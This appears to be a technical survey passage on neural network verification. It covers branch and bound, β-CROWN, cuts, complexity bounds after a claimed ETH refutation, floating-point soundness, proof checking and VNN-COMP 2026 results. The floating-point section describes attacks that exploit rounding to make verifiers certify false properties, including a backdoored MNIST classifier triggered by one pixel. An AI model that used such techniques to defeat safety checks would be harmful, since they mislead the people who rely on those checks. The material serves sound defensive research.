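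GCP-CROWN does not extend easily to perturbations measured by straight-line distance, though. Chiu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its cut-generating procedure does not produce suitable cuts for them. They included BICCOS, which uses both cuts and case splits. It verified 13.5% of the images on the CIFAR-10 network where affine-image SDP-CROWN verified 39.5% without cuts or case splits.

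## Can splitting into cases make the method complete?

Splitting into cases makes the method complete for ReLU networks. When a bound fails to settle a property, the verifier can split the problem into two cases, such as a chosen ReLU being on or off, and bound each separately. This method, called branch and bound, keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so the process always ends with a definite answer, though there may be too many cases to check in practice. On the two-input network, three cases are enough to prove y ≤ 2.5 without any cuts.

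### Splitting on signs

Suppose the verifier starts with the triangle bound, y ≤ 3, and splits on the sign of z1 = x1 + x2.

If z1 ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs zero, so y equals a2, which is at most 2. This case needs no further work.

If z1 ≥ 0, then a1 equals x1 + x2 exactly. The second ReLU still has its triangle, which gives a2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 and therefore

y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1.

This is 3 at the input (1, 1), no better than before. The second ReLU actually outputs 0 there, but the triangle allows 1. So the verifier has to split this case again on the sign of z2. With z2 ≥ 0, y equals 2·x1, and with z2 ≤ 0, it equals x1 + x2. Both are at most 2, which completes the proof.

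In the general method De Palma and colleagues describe, the verifier keeps a list of open cases. It drops a case once the upper bound on the violation there is at or below zero, and splits any case it cannot drop. It also runs the network on inputs that seem likely to violate the property, and stops as soon as one does.

Each split makes one ReLU linear within each case. After enough splits, the whole network is linear within a case, and the sign conditions are linear inequalities on the input. A linear program then finds the exact maximum violation and an input where the real network attains it. If that maximum is above zero, the input is a counterexample. Some combinations of signs are impossible for any input, so the verifier can drop those cases too. With n unstable ReLUs, there are at most 2^n final cases.

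The number of cases can come close to that limit even when the property looks easy. Take k separate copies of the small network, each with its own two inputs, and add up their outputs. The true maximum of the sum is 2k, and we want to prove that it never exceeds 2k + 0.5. The triangle bounds give a maximum of 3 for each copy that still needs a split, so one such copy is enough to make the proof fail. Every final case must therefore settle all k copies, and each copy needs three cases, so the proof needs 3^k cases. For 20 copies, with only 40 ReLUs, that is about 3.5 billion. The cuts from the previous section prove the same property without splitting, using two cuts per copy.

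### Splitting the inputs

The verifier can also cut the input box into smaller boxes. If it cuts the square at x1 = 0, the triangles give y ≤ 1.33 on the left half and y ≤ 2.67 on the right. Cutting the right half at x1 = 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4 on its two pieces, so three boxes are enough to prove y ≤ 2.5 on the whole square.

The property y ≤ 2 is also true, but splitting the inputs never proves it. Some box must contain the corner (1, 1), where z2 is zero, and the second ReLU stays unstable in that box no matter how small it is. If the box has sides h and k, the triangle bound is 2 + hk/(h + k), which is always above 2. Splitting on signs proves y ≤ 2 with the same three cases as before.

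This difficulty arises only when the largest violation is exactly zero, because otherwise the relaxation error eventually becomes smaller than the margin. Input splitting also works for curved activation functions, which have no on and off cases. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, explains that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these boxes at once.

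Splitting input ranges suits networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu. On an image with 784 pixels, halving every pixel's range once would create 2^784 boxes. De Palma and colleagues cite earlier work in which splitting on ReLUs worked better for convolutional networks with around a thousand neurons.

### β-CROWN: sign conditions as multipliers

A sign condition makes one ReLU linear and rules out part of the input set. Fast backward passes originally used only the linearity.

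The earlier example y − 3·ReLU(x1), whose best triangle bound is 2, shows the loss. When x1 ≤ 0, the last term is zero and the backward pass gives x1 + 2. The maximum of x1 + 2 over the whole square is 3, which is worse than the bound before the split.

β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each sign condition. Here the bound becomes the largest value of

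x1 + 2 − βx1.

The extra term is never negative when x1 ≤ 0, so every β gives a valid bound for this case. With β = 1 the bound is 2.

In the backward pass, if g_i is the weight that reaches neuron i's activation, the weight on its pre-activation becomes

v_i = g_i + β_i if the case has the ReLU on,  v_i = −β_i if it has it off.

Zhang and colleagues show that this is a special case of GCP-CROWN's formula, in which each sign condition acts as a cut on one neuron. β-CROWN needs only one extra addition per neuron, so it keeps most of CROWN's speed.

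Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU in a case, the best multipliers give the exact maximum for that case. A search that moves in small steps may only approach that maximum, so a strict guarantee of completeness also requires an exact linear-programming solver for the fully split cases.

### Which neuron to split first

In the example above, splitting on ReLU(x1) was a poor choice because it did not improve the bound. The case x1 ≥ 0 gives 2 − 2·x1, which is at most 2, and the other case also has a bound of 2. Splitting on z1 instead gives a bound of 1.5 in both cases, which is closer to the true maximum of 1.

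A verifier can find the best split by trying every neuron, but this requires computing two new bounds per neuron. The BaBSR rule instead gives each unstable neuron a quick score that estimates how much splitting it would help. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the standard rule in α,β-CROWN, uses those scores to make a shortlist, then computes bounds for both cases of each shortlisted neuron.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) go one level further in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*. Their method simulates a split, then a second split inside each of the two cases, and scores the result. It does this only near the top of the search, because a bad early choice duplicates work in every case below it. In α,β-CROWN, they used it for the first five rounds, with 15 candidate neurons per round, and then returned to FSB.

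The score favours splits that help both cases. If a split settles the signs of a other neurons in one case and b in the other, one version of the score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

A split that settles 9 in one case and 1 in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that settles 5 in each scores about 2.3. A lopsided split leaves one case almost as hard as the original problem.

In α,β-CROWN, lookahead settled 619 of 1,072 problems, only two more than FSB. It mainly saved time. On the properties it proved by branch and bound, the average time fell by 7.5% to 21.9%, depending on the network.

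The largest gain was in Marabou, the other verifier Davis and colleagues tested. On a set of 235 queries, lookahead raised the number solved from 30 to 47, a 57% increase. But the gain was sensitive to the depth setting, with 36, 47 and 36 queries solved at settings of 4, 5 and 6. On the digit classifiers tested with Marabou, the change ranged from three fewer queries solved to 11 more.

Lookahead also adds a fixed overhead that exceeds the time it saves on easy problems. It lengthened one of Marabou's easy queries from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, but shortened a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

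### Reusing what finished cases prove

Simulated splits also produce facts the verifier can keep. If one neuron is off whether a second neuron is on or off, then the first is off everywhere. In Marabou, fixing neurons as on or off this way saved about 33 seconds per solved query on one benchmark and made no difference to the number solved on another.

Davis and colleagues left this out of α,β-CROWN because they thought it would be unsound there, since CROWN's bounds can get looser when a neuron's limits get tighter. For example, with limits of −2 and 1.9, CROWN picks the flat lower line and gets a ≥ 0. If the lower limit rises to −1, CROWN switches to the steep line, a ≥ z, and the lower bound on a falls to −1. But if valid methods prove that a neuron has the same sign in both cases, it has that sign overall, so the drawback is looseness rather than unsoundness. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas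 for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses α-CROWN to find such facts and gives them to a logic solver that tracks which signs imply which others. On all four image benchmarks tested with α,β-CROWN, this proved more properties in less time on average. The lookahead took between 0.2% and 6% of the running time.

A finished case can also supply a cut. Duo Zhou and colleagues built BICCOS on this idea in 2024, and Ladner and colleagues list it among the components of α,β-CROWN. Suppose the verifier has proved the property whenever ReLUs 1 and 2 are on and ReLU 3 is off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of those signs different. With switches p that are 1 for on and 0 for off, this means

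p1 + p2 − p3 ≤ 1.

Unlike the cuts in the previous section, this cut excludes computations that the network can actually perform, but only ones for which the verifier has already proved the property.

The cut is useless by itself because every other case in the search already has one of the three signs reversed. It becomes useful if the verifier finds that the proof didn't depend on all three signs. For example, if the sign of ReLU 3 made no difference, the cut shortens to p1 + p2 ≤ 1, which also tightens the bounds in cases where ReLU 3 is on.

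### Shrinking the boxes inside each case

Each split could also tighten the limits on every other neuron, but recomputing them all takes too long. According to *Clip-and-Verify*, existing verifiers therefore compute the limits on hidden neurons once, before the first split, and reuse them for every case.

Recomputing the limits after a split can change which split is best. In the example of y − 3·ReLU(x1), splitting on ReLU(x1) gained nothing with the original limits of ±2 on z1 and z2. But if x1 is between −1 and 0, both pre-activations lie in [−2, 1], and if x1 is between 0 and 1, both lie in [−1, 2]. With these limits the bound falls to 4/3 in both cases, which is lower than the 1.5 from splitting on z1, where new limits don't help.

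*Clip-and-Verify* updates the limits in two ways. One of them, relaxed clipping, uses the linear constraints of a case to shrink the input box. It then computes new limits by evaluating the linear bounds from an earlier backward pass, without repeating the pass. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per case, while a new pass can take 10 seconds.

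Some constraints remove part of a box without allowing a smaller box. On the full square, the condition x1 + x2 ≥ 0 removes half the inputs, but x1 and x2 can each still be as low as −1, so relaxed clipping gains nothing. Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to each neuron. For a neuron that computes 2·x1 + x2, it raises the lower limit from −3 to −1, because 2·x1 + x2 equals x1 + (x1 + x2), and the constraint keeps the sum in parentheses from being negative.

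With one constraint, the calculation has only one multiplier to choose. Suppose x1 is limited to values from −1 to 0 and the verifier wants an upper limit on z2 = x1 − x2 in the case z1 ≥ 0. It adds β(x1 + x2), which gives

(1 + β)x1 + (β − 1)x2.

The largest value of this expression is |β − 1|, so β = 1 gives z2 ≤ 0. The bound can only change slope where the coefficient of some input becomes zero, so the verifier finds the best β by sorting those points, without needing a step size. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

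The new limit implies that the second ReLU is off whenever the first is on. A single split then gives the true maximum of 0 for w, the smaller of the two activations. The convex hull of each whole layer gave a looser upper bound of ½.

In tests inside the verifier, one round of complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds. Gurobi, limited to ten steps, took 2.47 seconds to produce bounds of similar accuracy. Clipping reduced the number of cases by 96% on the best benchmark and by less on the others.

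### How much cuts reduce the splitting

Zhang and colleagues tested GCP-CROWN on oval20, a set of robustness properties for three CIFAR-10 networks. There are 100 properties per network, and each had a time limit of one hour. GCP-CROWN without cuts is β-CROWN, so comparing the two shows roughly what the cuts add.

| Network | Method | Average time | Average number of branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
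| Base | β-CROWN | 118.23 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| Base | GCP-CROWN | 4.07 s | 2,581 | 0% |
| Wide | β-CROWN | 78.32 s | 116,913 | 2% |
| Wide | GCP-CROWN | 3.02 s | 2,095 | 0% |
| Deep | β-CROWN | 5.69 s | 41 | 0% |
| Deep | GCP-CROWN | 3.87 s | 111 | 0% |

On the Base network, the average time fell by a factor of 29, mostly because of the three properties on which β-CROWN timed out. Each time-out counts as 3,600 seconds, so these three account for 108 of the 118 seconds β-CROWN averaged per property. On the other 97 properties, it averaged about 10.5 seconds. The cuts therefore helped most by making the few hardest properties solvable. On the Deep network, which β-CROWN already handled easily, GCP-CROWN used more branches.

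The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cuts. GCP-CROWN also ran a mixed-integer solver on the processor cores, and while most verifiers bound the hardest cases first, it started with the easiest so that stronger cuts could be found before it reached the hard ones.

Cuts are less effective without fast bounding. Zhang and colleagues gave the Base problems to a mixed-integer solver, along with limits on the hidden neurons from α-CROWN. The solver needed only 8,523 branches on average, but took 335.5 seconds and timed out on 3% of the problems.

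On the harder set oval21, GCP-CROWN verified 22 properties according to the paper's text, but 23 according to its results table. The table is probably right, because its 23 proofs, four time-outs and three properties refuted by an attack account for all 30 properties. The best entrants in the 2021 competition had each verified 11. On a second set from that competition, with 72 properties of residual networks, the gain was smaller, from 58 to 63.

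### How often verifiers still run out of time

A complete verifier eventually reaches an answer, but in practice it has a time limit. According to Ladner and colleagues, whoever proposes a benchmark for VNN-COMP 2026 sets a limit for each problem, and these limits can total at most six hours. A benchmark could have six problems with an hour each, for example, or 100 problems with 3.6 minutes each. A verifier scores no points on a problem if it times out or answers "unknown".

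Shorter time limits can be enough for easier queries. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to check parts of small networks, with at most 45 seconds of branch and bound per query. In the main experiments, 1% of robustness queries timed out on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6% on traffic signs, and 5% on TaxiNet, a network that takes aircraft camera images as input. The TaxiNet queries ran on two CPU cores without a GPU, which may explain part of their higher timeout rate.

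### What theory says about the worst case

Verification is NP-hard, but NP-hardness does not establish how slow the best algorithm must be, as Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh explain in a survey of lower bounds. It is consistent with a running time of n^(log n), which grows far more slowly than 2^n.

To get stronger lower bounds, researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Under ETH, 3-SAT stays exponentially hard when the number of clauses is proportional to n. Sälzer and Lange's 3-SAT network has two ReLUs per variable and one per clause, so its number of ReLUs is then also proportional to n. ETH therefore implies that verification takes time exponential in the number of ReLUs in the worst case.

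In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that ETH is false, with a computer-checked version. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the proof gives an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute ETH.

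The published bounds most directly affected are those of Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They study a method that lists every region of the input space on which the network is linear and solves a linear program in each. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer has on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. For the small network, this formula gives four, one for each sign pattern. In the latest version of the paper, from September 2026, they conclude that under ETH this listing is essentially the best possible method. The table shows which of their results depended on ETH, where N is the length of the network's description.

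| Result | Depends on ETH? |
|---|---|
| With a fixed number of layers, time must grow like n^(Ω(d)) | yes |
| With a fixed number of inputs, time must grow like n^(Ω(ℓ)) | yes |
| No algorithm takes time N^(o((ℓ+d)²)) | yes |
| Verification is NP-hard, even for a fixed small number of inputs | no |
| Verification is W-hard in d and in ℓ | no |

W-hardness is evidence against any algorithm whose running time is a polynomial in N multiplied by a factor that depends only on d (or only on ℓ). It relies on the assumption, weaker than ETH, that certain problems, such as finding k mutually connected points in a graph (a clique), have no such algorithm. ETH had been one reason to believe this assumption, because it implies the assumption for cliques, as Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum note in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem*. The refutation removes this reason but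 does not show that the assumption is false.

The bounds in the first three rows may also still be true, since a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as Fortnow points out. Froese and colleagues prove their bound for d by turning the search for a clique of size k into a verification problem whose number of inputs is proportional to k. That construction doesn't use ETH, so a verifier much faster than n^d would still give a much faster way to find cliques, and the refutation doesn't provide one.

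It also doesn't provide a faster verifier. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Rewriting a network's arithmetic as logical clauses would probably have the same drawback. The algorithm is no help in practice even for 3-SAT. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the clause-learning method that practical logic solvers use.

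## Does the proof hold for the network that actually runs?

A verifier's proof usually applies to an idealised network that computes with real numbers, but the program that runs on a device may behave slightly differently. The bounds in the earlier sections are mathematically sound, but the verifier is software with its own bugs and rounding errors. The deployed network also rounds, and its output depends on the hardware and the order of operations. Attackers have exploited rounding in both the verifier and the network to get false properties "proved", and ordinary bugs have also produced false proofs. Duality helps with the verifier's rounding, because multipliers from an inaccurate search still give a valid bound if the final evaluation is accurate.

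### How rounding changes the output

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about 16 in double precision and 7 in single precision. The computer rounds the result of each operation to a number it can store, so the order of operations can change the answer. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give the example of 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20. Working from left to right in double precision gives 0, because 2020 is too small to change the stored value of 10^20. Computing 10^20 − 10^20 first and then adding 2020 gives 2020.

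The same effect appears if we run the small network on an imaginary computer that keeps two significant digits. Let both inputs run from −0.97 to 0.97. The true maximum of y is then 1.94, so a complete verifier can prove y ≤ 1.95. At the input (0.97, 0.09), z1 is 1.06, which the computer rounds to 1.1, and z2 is 0.88. Their sum is 1.98, which it rounds to 2.0, so the running network violates this bound. Both ReLUs are on at this input, so another program could correctly simplify the network to 2·x1. That program gets 1.94 and rounds it to 1.9, which satisfies the bound.

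Real computers make much smaller errors. They matter when the output is extremely close to the property's limit, or when large weights magnify them.

### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the mixed-integer encoding to Gurobi. Other researchers had already seen MIPVerify and Reluplex give occasional wrong results on large benchmarks. Jia and Rinard looked for such errors systematically, in three steps:

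1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. Darkening it by a further factor of 10^−7 made the proof fail.
2. They used the verifier to find the allowed perturbation that brought a wrong label closest to the right one.
3. They changed the pixels of that perturbed image at random by up to 2 × 10^−7, and kept the changes that helped the wrong label.

The third step works because changes this small move the scores erratically, even when no ReLU switches on or off. Rounding causes this movement, so it differs between programs. Jia and Rinard tested five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, each on 32 digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out. The attack succeeded in 32 of 64 cases for the Winograd algorithm, which is fast but rounds less accurately, and in 8 of 64 for the most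 resistant of the five.

The 82 cases show that the proof gives no guarantee against someone who can choose the inputs. They don't measure how often proofs fail for ordinary images, because these images were tuned to the limit of what the verifier could prove.

Loose bounds give an incomplete verifier some protection. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones. To mislead CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design the network as well. Verifiers often merge ReLUs that are always on with the next layer, as in the simplification to 2·x1 above, and Jia and Rinard used the fact that the merged weights round differently from the layers they replace. In the designed network, one neuron's pre-activation can reach zero but never exceed it in exact arithmetic, so CROWN proves that the neuron is always off. The rival label has a fixed score of 10^−7. In each of the five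 programs, Jia and Rinard found an allowed input for which rounding switched the neuron on and changed the label.

Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 as a precaution does not guarantee that the claim holds. A network's last layers can multiply its scores by 10^7, which turns a rounding error into a difference of ordinary size.

Zombori and colleagues built a network in which the error is large from the start. The largest value of one neuron is ω − ω + 1, where ω is above 2^53. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, which matches exact arithmetic. The solver inside MIPVerify may add the terms in another order and wrongly get 0, which hides the inputs that violate the property.

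They tried 8,500 versions of this network with three solvers, and MIPVerify missed the violation every time. They also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers, because weights above 2^53 are easy to notice. For ω = 2^54, this brings the typical weight down to about 6.5 with 20 layers and 2.1 with 50. All three solvers still missed the violation for 92% to 99% of the networks at ω = 2^54, and for every network at larger values.

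Such a network can serve as a backdoor in a digit classifier. Zombori and colleagues chose the top left pixel as the trigger because it is black in every MNIST image. The classifier behaves normally until someone brightens that pixel. Changing the weights very slightly defeats this attack, but the researchers expect that other attacks are possible.

This attack does not work on verifiers that bound their own rounding errors. In 2025 researchers targeted the deployed network instead, building networks that behave as verified in full precision but change their predicted class in a particular deployment environment. According to their analysis, this misleads every sound verifier they knew of, since those verifiers analyse the full-precision network. To rule out such behaviour, a proof has to specify the precision and the order of operations it covers.

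### What competition results can detect

VNN-COMP has no independent list of correct answers for most of its problems. When two verifiers disagree, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample and accept it if the output violates the property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports a problem with this check in 2025. The same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, and so violate the property on one machine but not on another.

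The organisers scored that year's results twice, first with no tolerance and then with a tolerance that accepted counterexamples missing a violation by up to 10^−6. The tolerance raised the number of incorrect answers from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect answers under either rule.

A tolerance can make a correct proof look wrong. Splitting on signs proves that the small network satisfies y ≤ 2 on the full square. But y is exactly 2 at the input (1, 0), so with a tolerance of 10^−6 that input would count as a counterexample.

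Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for the 2026 competition. A counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers compute its output with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample also shows that any verifier claiming to have proved the property was wrong. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 10^−4 is allowed, the verifier that found the counterexample gets full points, but the others lose none. The reference output is still rounded, so the result in the closest cases still depends on the chosen software.

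Under these rules, eight of the 13 verifiers gave incorrect or unsupported answers in the main track:

| Verifier | Incorrect or unsupported | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | sentence classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | networks that encode 3-SAT problems (14) |
| ACT | 10 | digits altered by a generative network (7) |
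| SobolBox | 2 | image generators (2) |
| CORA | 1 | networks that encode 3-SAT problems (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

These counts combine false proofs with claimed violations that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples, and the organisers accepted none of them. Its 955 errors were therefore probably caused more by its output code than by its bounds.

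The counts also miss false proofs when no other verifier finds a counterexample. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and reports a property as proved if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still credited 204 of them as proofs and penalised SobolBox only twice.

ACT reported proving every property in a set of 200 problems about vision transformers, a more complex kind of image classifier. α,β-CROWN proved 123, and no verifier found a counterexample to any of the properties. ACT's other 77 proofs may be correct, but the competition has no way to check them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case from 2023, when Marabou reported proofs for a whole set of vision transformer problems and no verifier found a counterexample. Those results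 later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

### Planting counterexamples

SoundnessBench addresses this gap with properties known to be false. Zhou and colleagues train small classifiers on random data and plant counterexamples near the edges of the allowed input boxes. They also include inputs with no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

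The training loss has two competing parts. One pushes each planted point to the wrong label, but only by a small margin, because a large margin would make the point easier to find. The other is adversarial training, which removes the counterexamples that an attack can find. It reuses the perturbations from the last 300 rounds, since training on new ones alone tends to undo earlier progress. Zhou and colleagues then discarded any planted point if much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, found a counterexample in its box. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks they examined, these points were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary.

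With a limit of 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly reported ten of the 206 false properties as proved when splitting on activations. All ten were on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. Both verifiers compute bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which treated the distance between neighbouring windows as always equal to the window size. When the two differed, it returned invalid bounds without warning. Until auto_LiRPA's developers fixed the bug, agreement between the two verifiers was weak evidence on such networks, because they shared the faulty code.

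The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false properties as proven, on tanh networks and vision transformers. Its developers suspect that the errors came from its connection to one of Gurobi's solvers, but the exact cause is unknown.

No verifier made this mistake on the 137 false properties of plain ReLU networks. This is reassuring, but a verifier also avoids the mistake if it runs out of time. The verifiers often reached no answer on true properties of the same kind of network, so they had fewer chances to make a mistake.

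The 2026 competition used a newer set of 60 such problems. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of them, and Vibecheck, the runner-up, found counterexamples for 39. So the best verifiers can now find many counterexamples that the problems' designers tried to hide.

### Rough search, exact check

Since any multipliers give a valid dual bound, a verifier can search for them in fast, low-precision arithmetic and then evaluate the dual function once with care. Suppose the search on the small network over the full square stops at μ1 = −0.4999 and μ2 = −0.5001 instead of −½. Exact evaluation of the bound on y gives

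1.0002 + 1.0002 + 1 + 0.0002 = 3.0006.

The errors raise the bound by 0.0006, but they cannot make it invalid. By contrast, MIPVerify relied on the solver's result that no counterexample exists and had no way to check it.

For a ReLU network, the final evaluation can use exact fractions, because every floating-point number is a fraction. A faster option is outward rounding, which rounds every upper limit up and every lower limit down. The resulting bound is slightly looser than the exact one but still valid. Outward rounding also works for sigmoids, whose values generally aren't fractions.

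The limits on hidden neurons need the same treatment, because a dual bound is valid only if every true computation lies inside the boxes those limits define. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation can reach 10^−9, but a rounding error puts its upper limit just below zero, so the verifier treats the neuron as always off. If the next weight is 10^9, the bound leaves out a contribution of up to 1, even if the final evaluation is exact. When the verifier computes the limits with interval arithmetic or backward passes, it can round each one outward as it goes. If the limits come from a dual search, it can re-evaluate each one from its multipliers.

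All this makes the bound valid for the real-number network. To cover the running network, the verifier must also allow for that network's own rounding. Suppose the computed pre-activation of neuron i can differ from the exact value of W_ix + b_i by at most δ_i. In the Lagrangian, the bracket for that neuron is then no longer zero, but its size is at most δ_i. For a ReLU network this gives

largest violation ≤ g(μ, λ) + Σ_i |μ_i| δ_i,

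if the boxes contain all the computed values. A ReLU adds no error of its own, because it either copies a number or returns zero. On the two-digit computer, numbers between 1 and 10 have rounding errors of up to 0.05. With both multipliers at −½, the sum adds 0.05 to the bound, and rounding the final addition can add another 0.05. The bound on y rises from 3 to 3.1.

A standard error analysis gives a value for δ_i that holds for every order of addition. In single precision, this value is about 6 × 10^−8 times the number of inputs, times the sum of the absolute values of the terms. For 784 pixels, that is roughly 0.00005 times the sum. The formula assumes direct multiplication and addition. Jia and Rinard note that algorithms such as Winograd, or hardware with lower precision, would need a different analysis, and they recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover. DeepZ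 and DeepPoly already track rounding in direct sums. PyRAT had no incorrect answers in 2026, and its developers say it also accounts for rounding when it runs on ordinary processors.

Another option is to remove the rounding errors from the network. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting activations to multiples of one number, s_0, and weights to multiples of another, s_1. Every exact sum is then a multiple of s_0s_1. If the computed sum is always off by less than half of s_0s_1, rounding it to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value on any machine. But such networks are less flexible than ordinary ones, and there has been less research on training them to be robust.

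### Proofs that another program can check

Unlike a counterexample, a verifier's claim of a proof usually comes with no evidence that anyone can check. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers can have more than 20,000 lines of code, so bugs are inevitable. Verifying all that code is rarely practical. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends that verifiers write out a proof for a small separate program to check, so that only this program has to be correct.

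For a verifier that splits cases, the proof is a tree with a set of weights at each final case. The weights show how to combine the linear constraints of that case into a contradiction. The proof of y ≤ 2.5 on the small network has three final cases. In the case with both ReLUs on, the constraints are

y = z1 + z2,  z1 = x1 + x2,  z2 = x1 − x2,  x1 ≤ 1.

Adding the three equations and twice the inequality gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts the assumption that y is above 2.5. By Farkas' lemma, weights that give such a contradiction exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. These weights play the same role as dual multipliers, so the verifier can again search for them approximately and leave the exact arithmetic to the checker.

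*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such proofs to Marabou. The checker mostly goes through the tree and adds up weighted constraints. It does no division, so rounding is easier to control. If a rounding error leads Marabou to produce a false proof, the check fails at one of the final cases and the user gets a warning.

Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou and written in C++, so it could contain bugs too. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). This let them use exact arithmetic and prove that the checker accepts only valid proofs.

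The main drawback of a proof is its size. It needs at least one entry per final case, so the 20 copies of the small network from the last section would need about 3.5 billion entries without cuts. Even with better methods, some proofs probably have to be long, because proving a property is coNP-complete. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) lists two ways proofs slow a verifier down: they use a lot of memory, and the verifier has to switch off any optimisations the proof format does not support.

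Marabou also records many intermediate results that the final argument may not need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes the unnecessary ones. Its best method reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%, but the verifier still has to produce the full proof first.

Proofs from verifiers other than Marabou can now be checked too. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* defines a format based on the tree of ReLU signs, which many verifiers already build as they split cases. Its checker comes with a proof of correctness and was much faster than earlier checkers on 400 problems. The format records the cases but not how the verifier bounded them, so the checker has to redo some of that work.

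Even a checked proof applies only to the network described in the proof file, which is normally the one that computes with real numbers. To cover the deployed network, the constraints would have to include rounding errors like the δ_i above.

The organisers of VNN-COMP want to require proofs eventually. Proofs would also make it less important who or what wrote a verifier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. The competition found no incorrect answers from Vibecheck in 2026, but without proofs it could detect mistakes only when another verifier found a counterexample.

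## Which networks and properties can be verified today?

Verifiers can settle most questions about small control networks, and many about image classifiers when the pixels change very slightly. At VNN-COMP 2026, the best verifier settled 94% of the problems in the main track, including some about a network with 138 million parameters. That share overstates what verifiers can do in general, partly because the teams that build them vote on which problems count. Verifiers can't yet handle large language models, because attention makes the bounds loose and nobody knows how to write "causes no harm" as an inequality on a network's output.

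### The 2026 results

The main track had 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 problems about 467 networks. Each team picked one of three cloud machines of equal cost, and the organisers ran every verifier themselves. A verifier that led on every benchmark would score 2,400 points. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the top four:

| Verifier | Score | Proved | Refuted | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
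| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |

In 2025, seven verifiers competed on 16 main benchmarks, and Kaulen and colleagues ranked α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. NeuralSAT lost its lead over PyRAT in 2026 only because of penalties for its incorrect answers.

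Vibecheck, which Wehbe and Bak built with Claude Code (mostly using the model Opus 4.8), came second in its first year. It adds a branch-and-bound routine for graphics processors, which its developers describe as "maybe new", to methods that other verifiers already had, such as bound propagation with optimised slopes and a mixed-integer solver. Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, an older verifier that finished 11th, although it ran without a graphics processor and entered only about half of the benchmarks. Vibecheck finished 65 points behind the winner, α,β-CROWN. More than half of that gap comes from one traffic-sign benchmark, where Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36.

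### Why 94% overstates what verifiers can do

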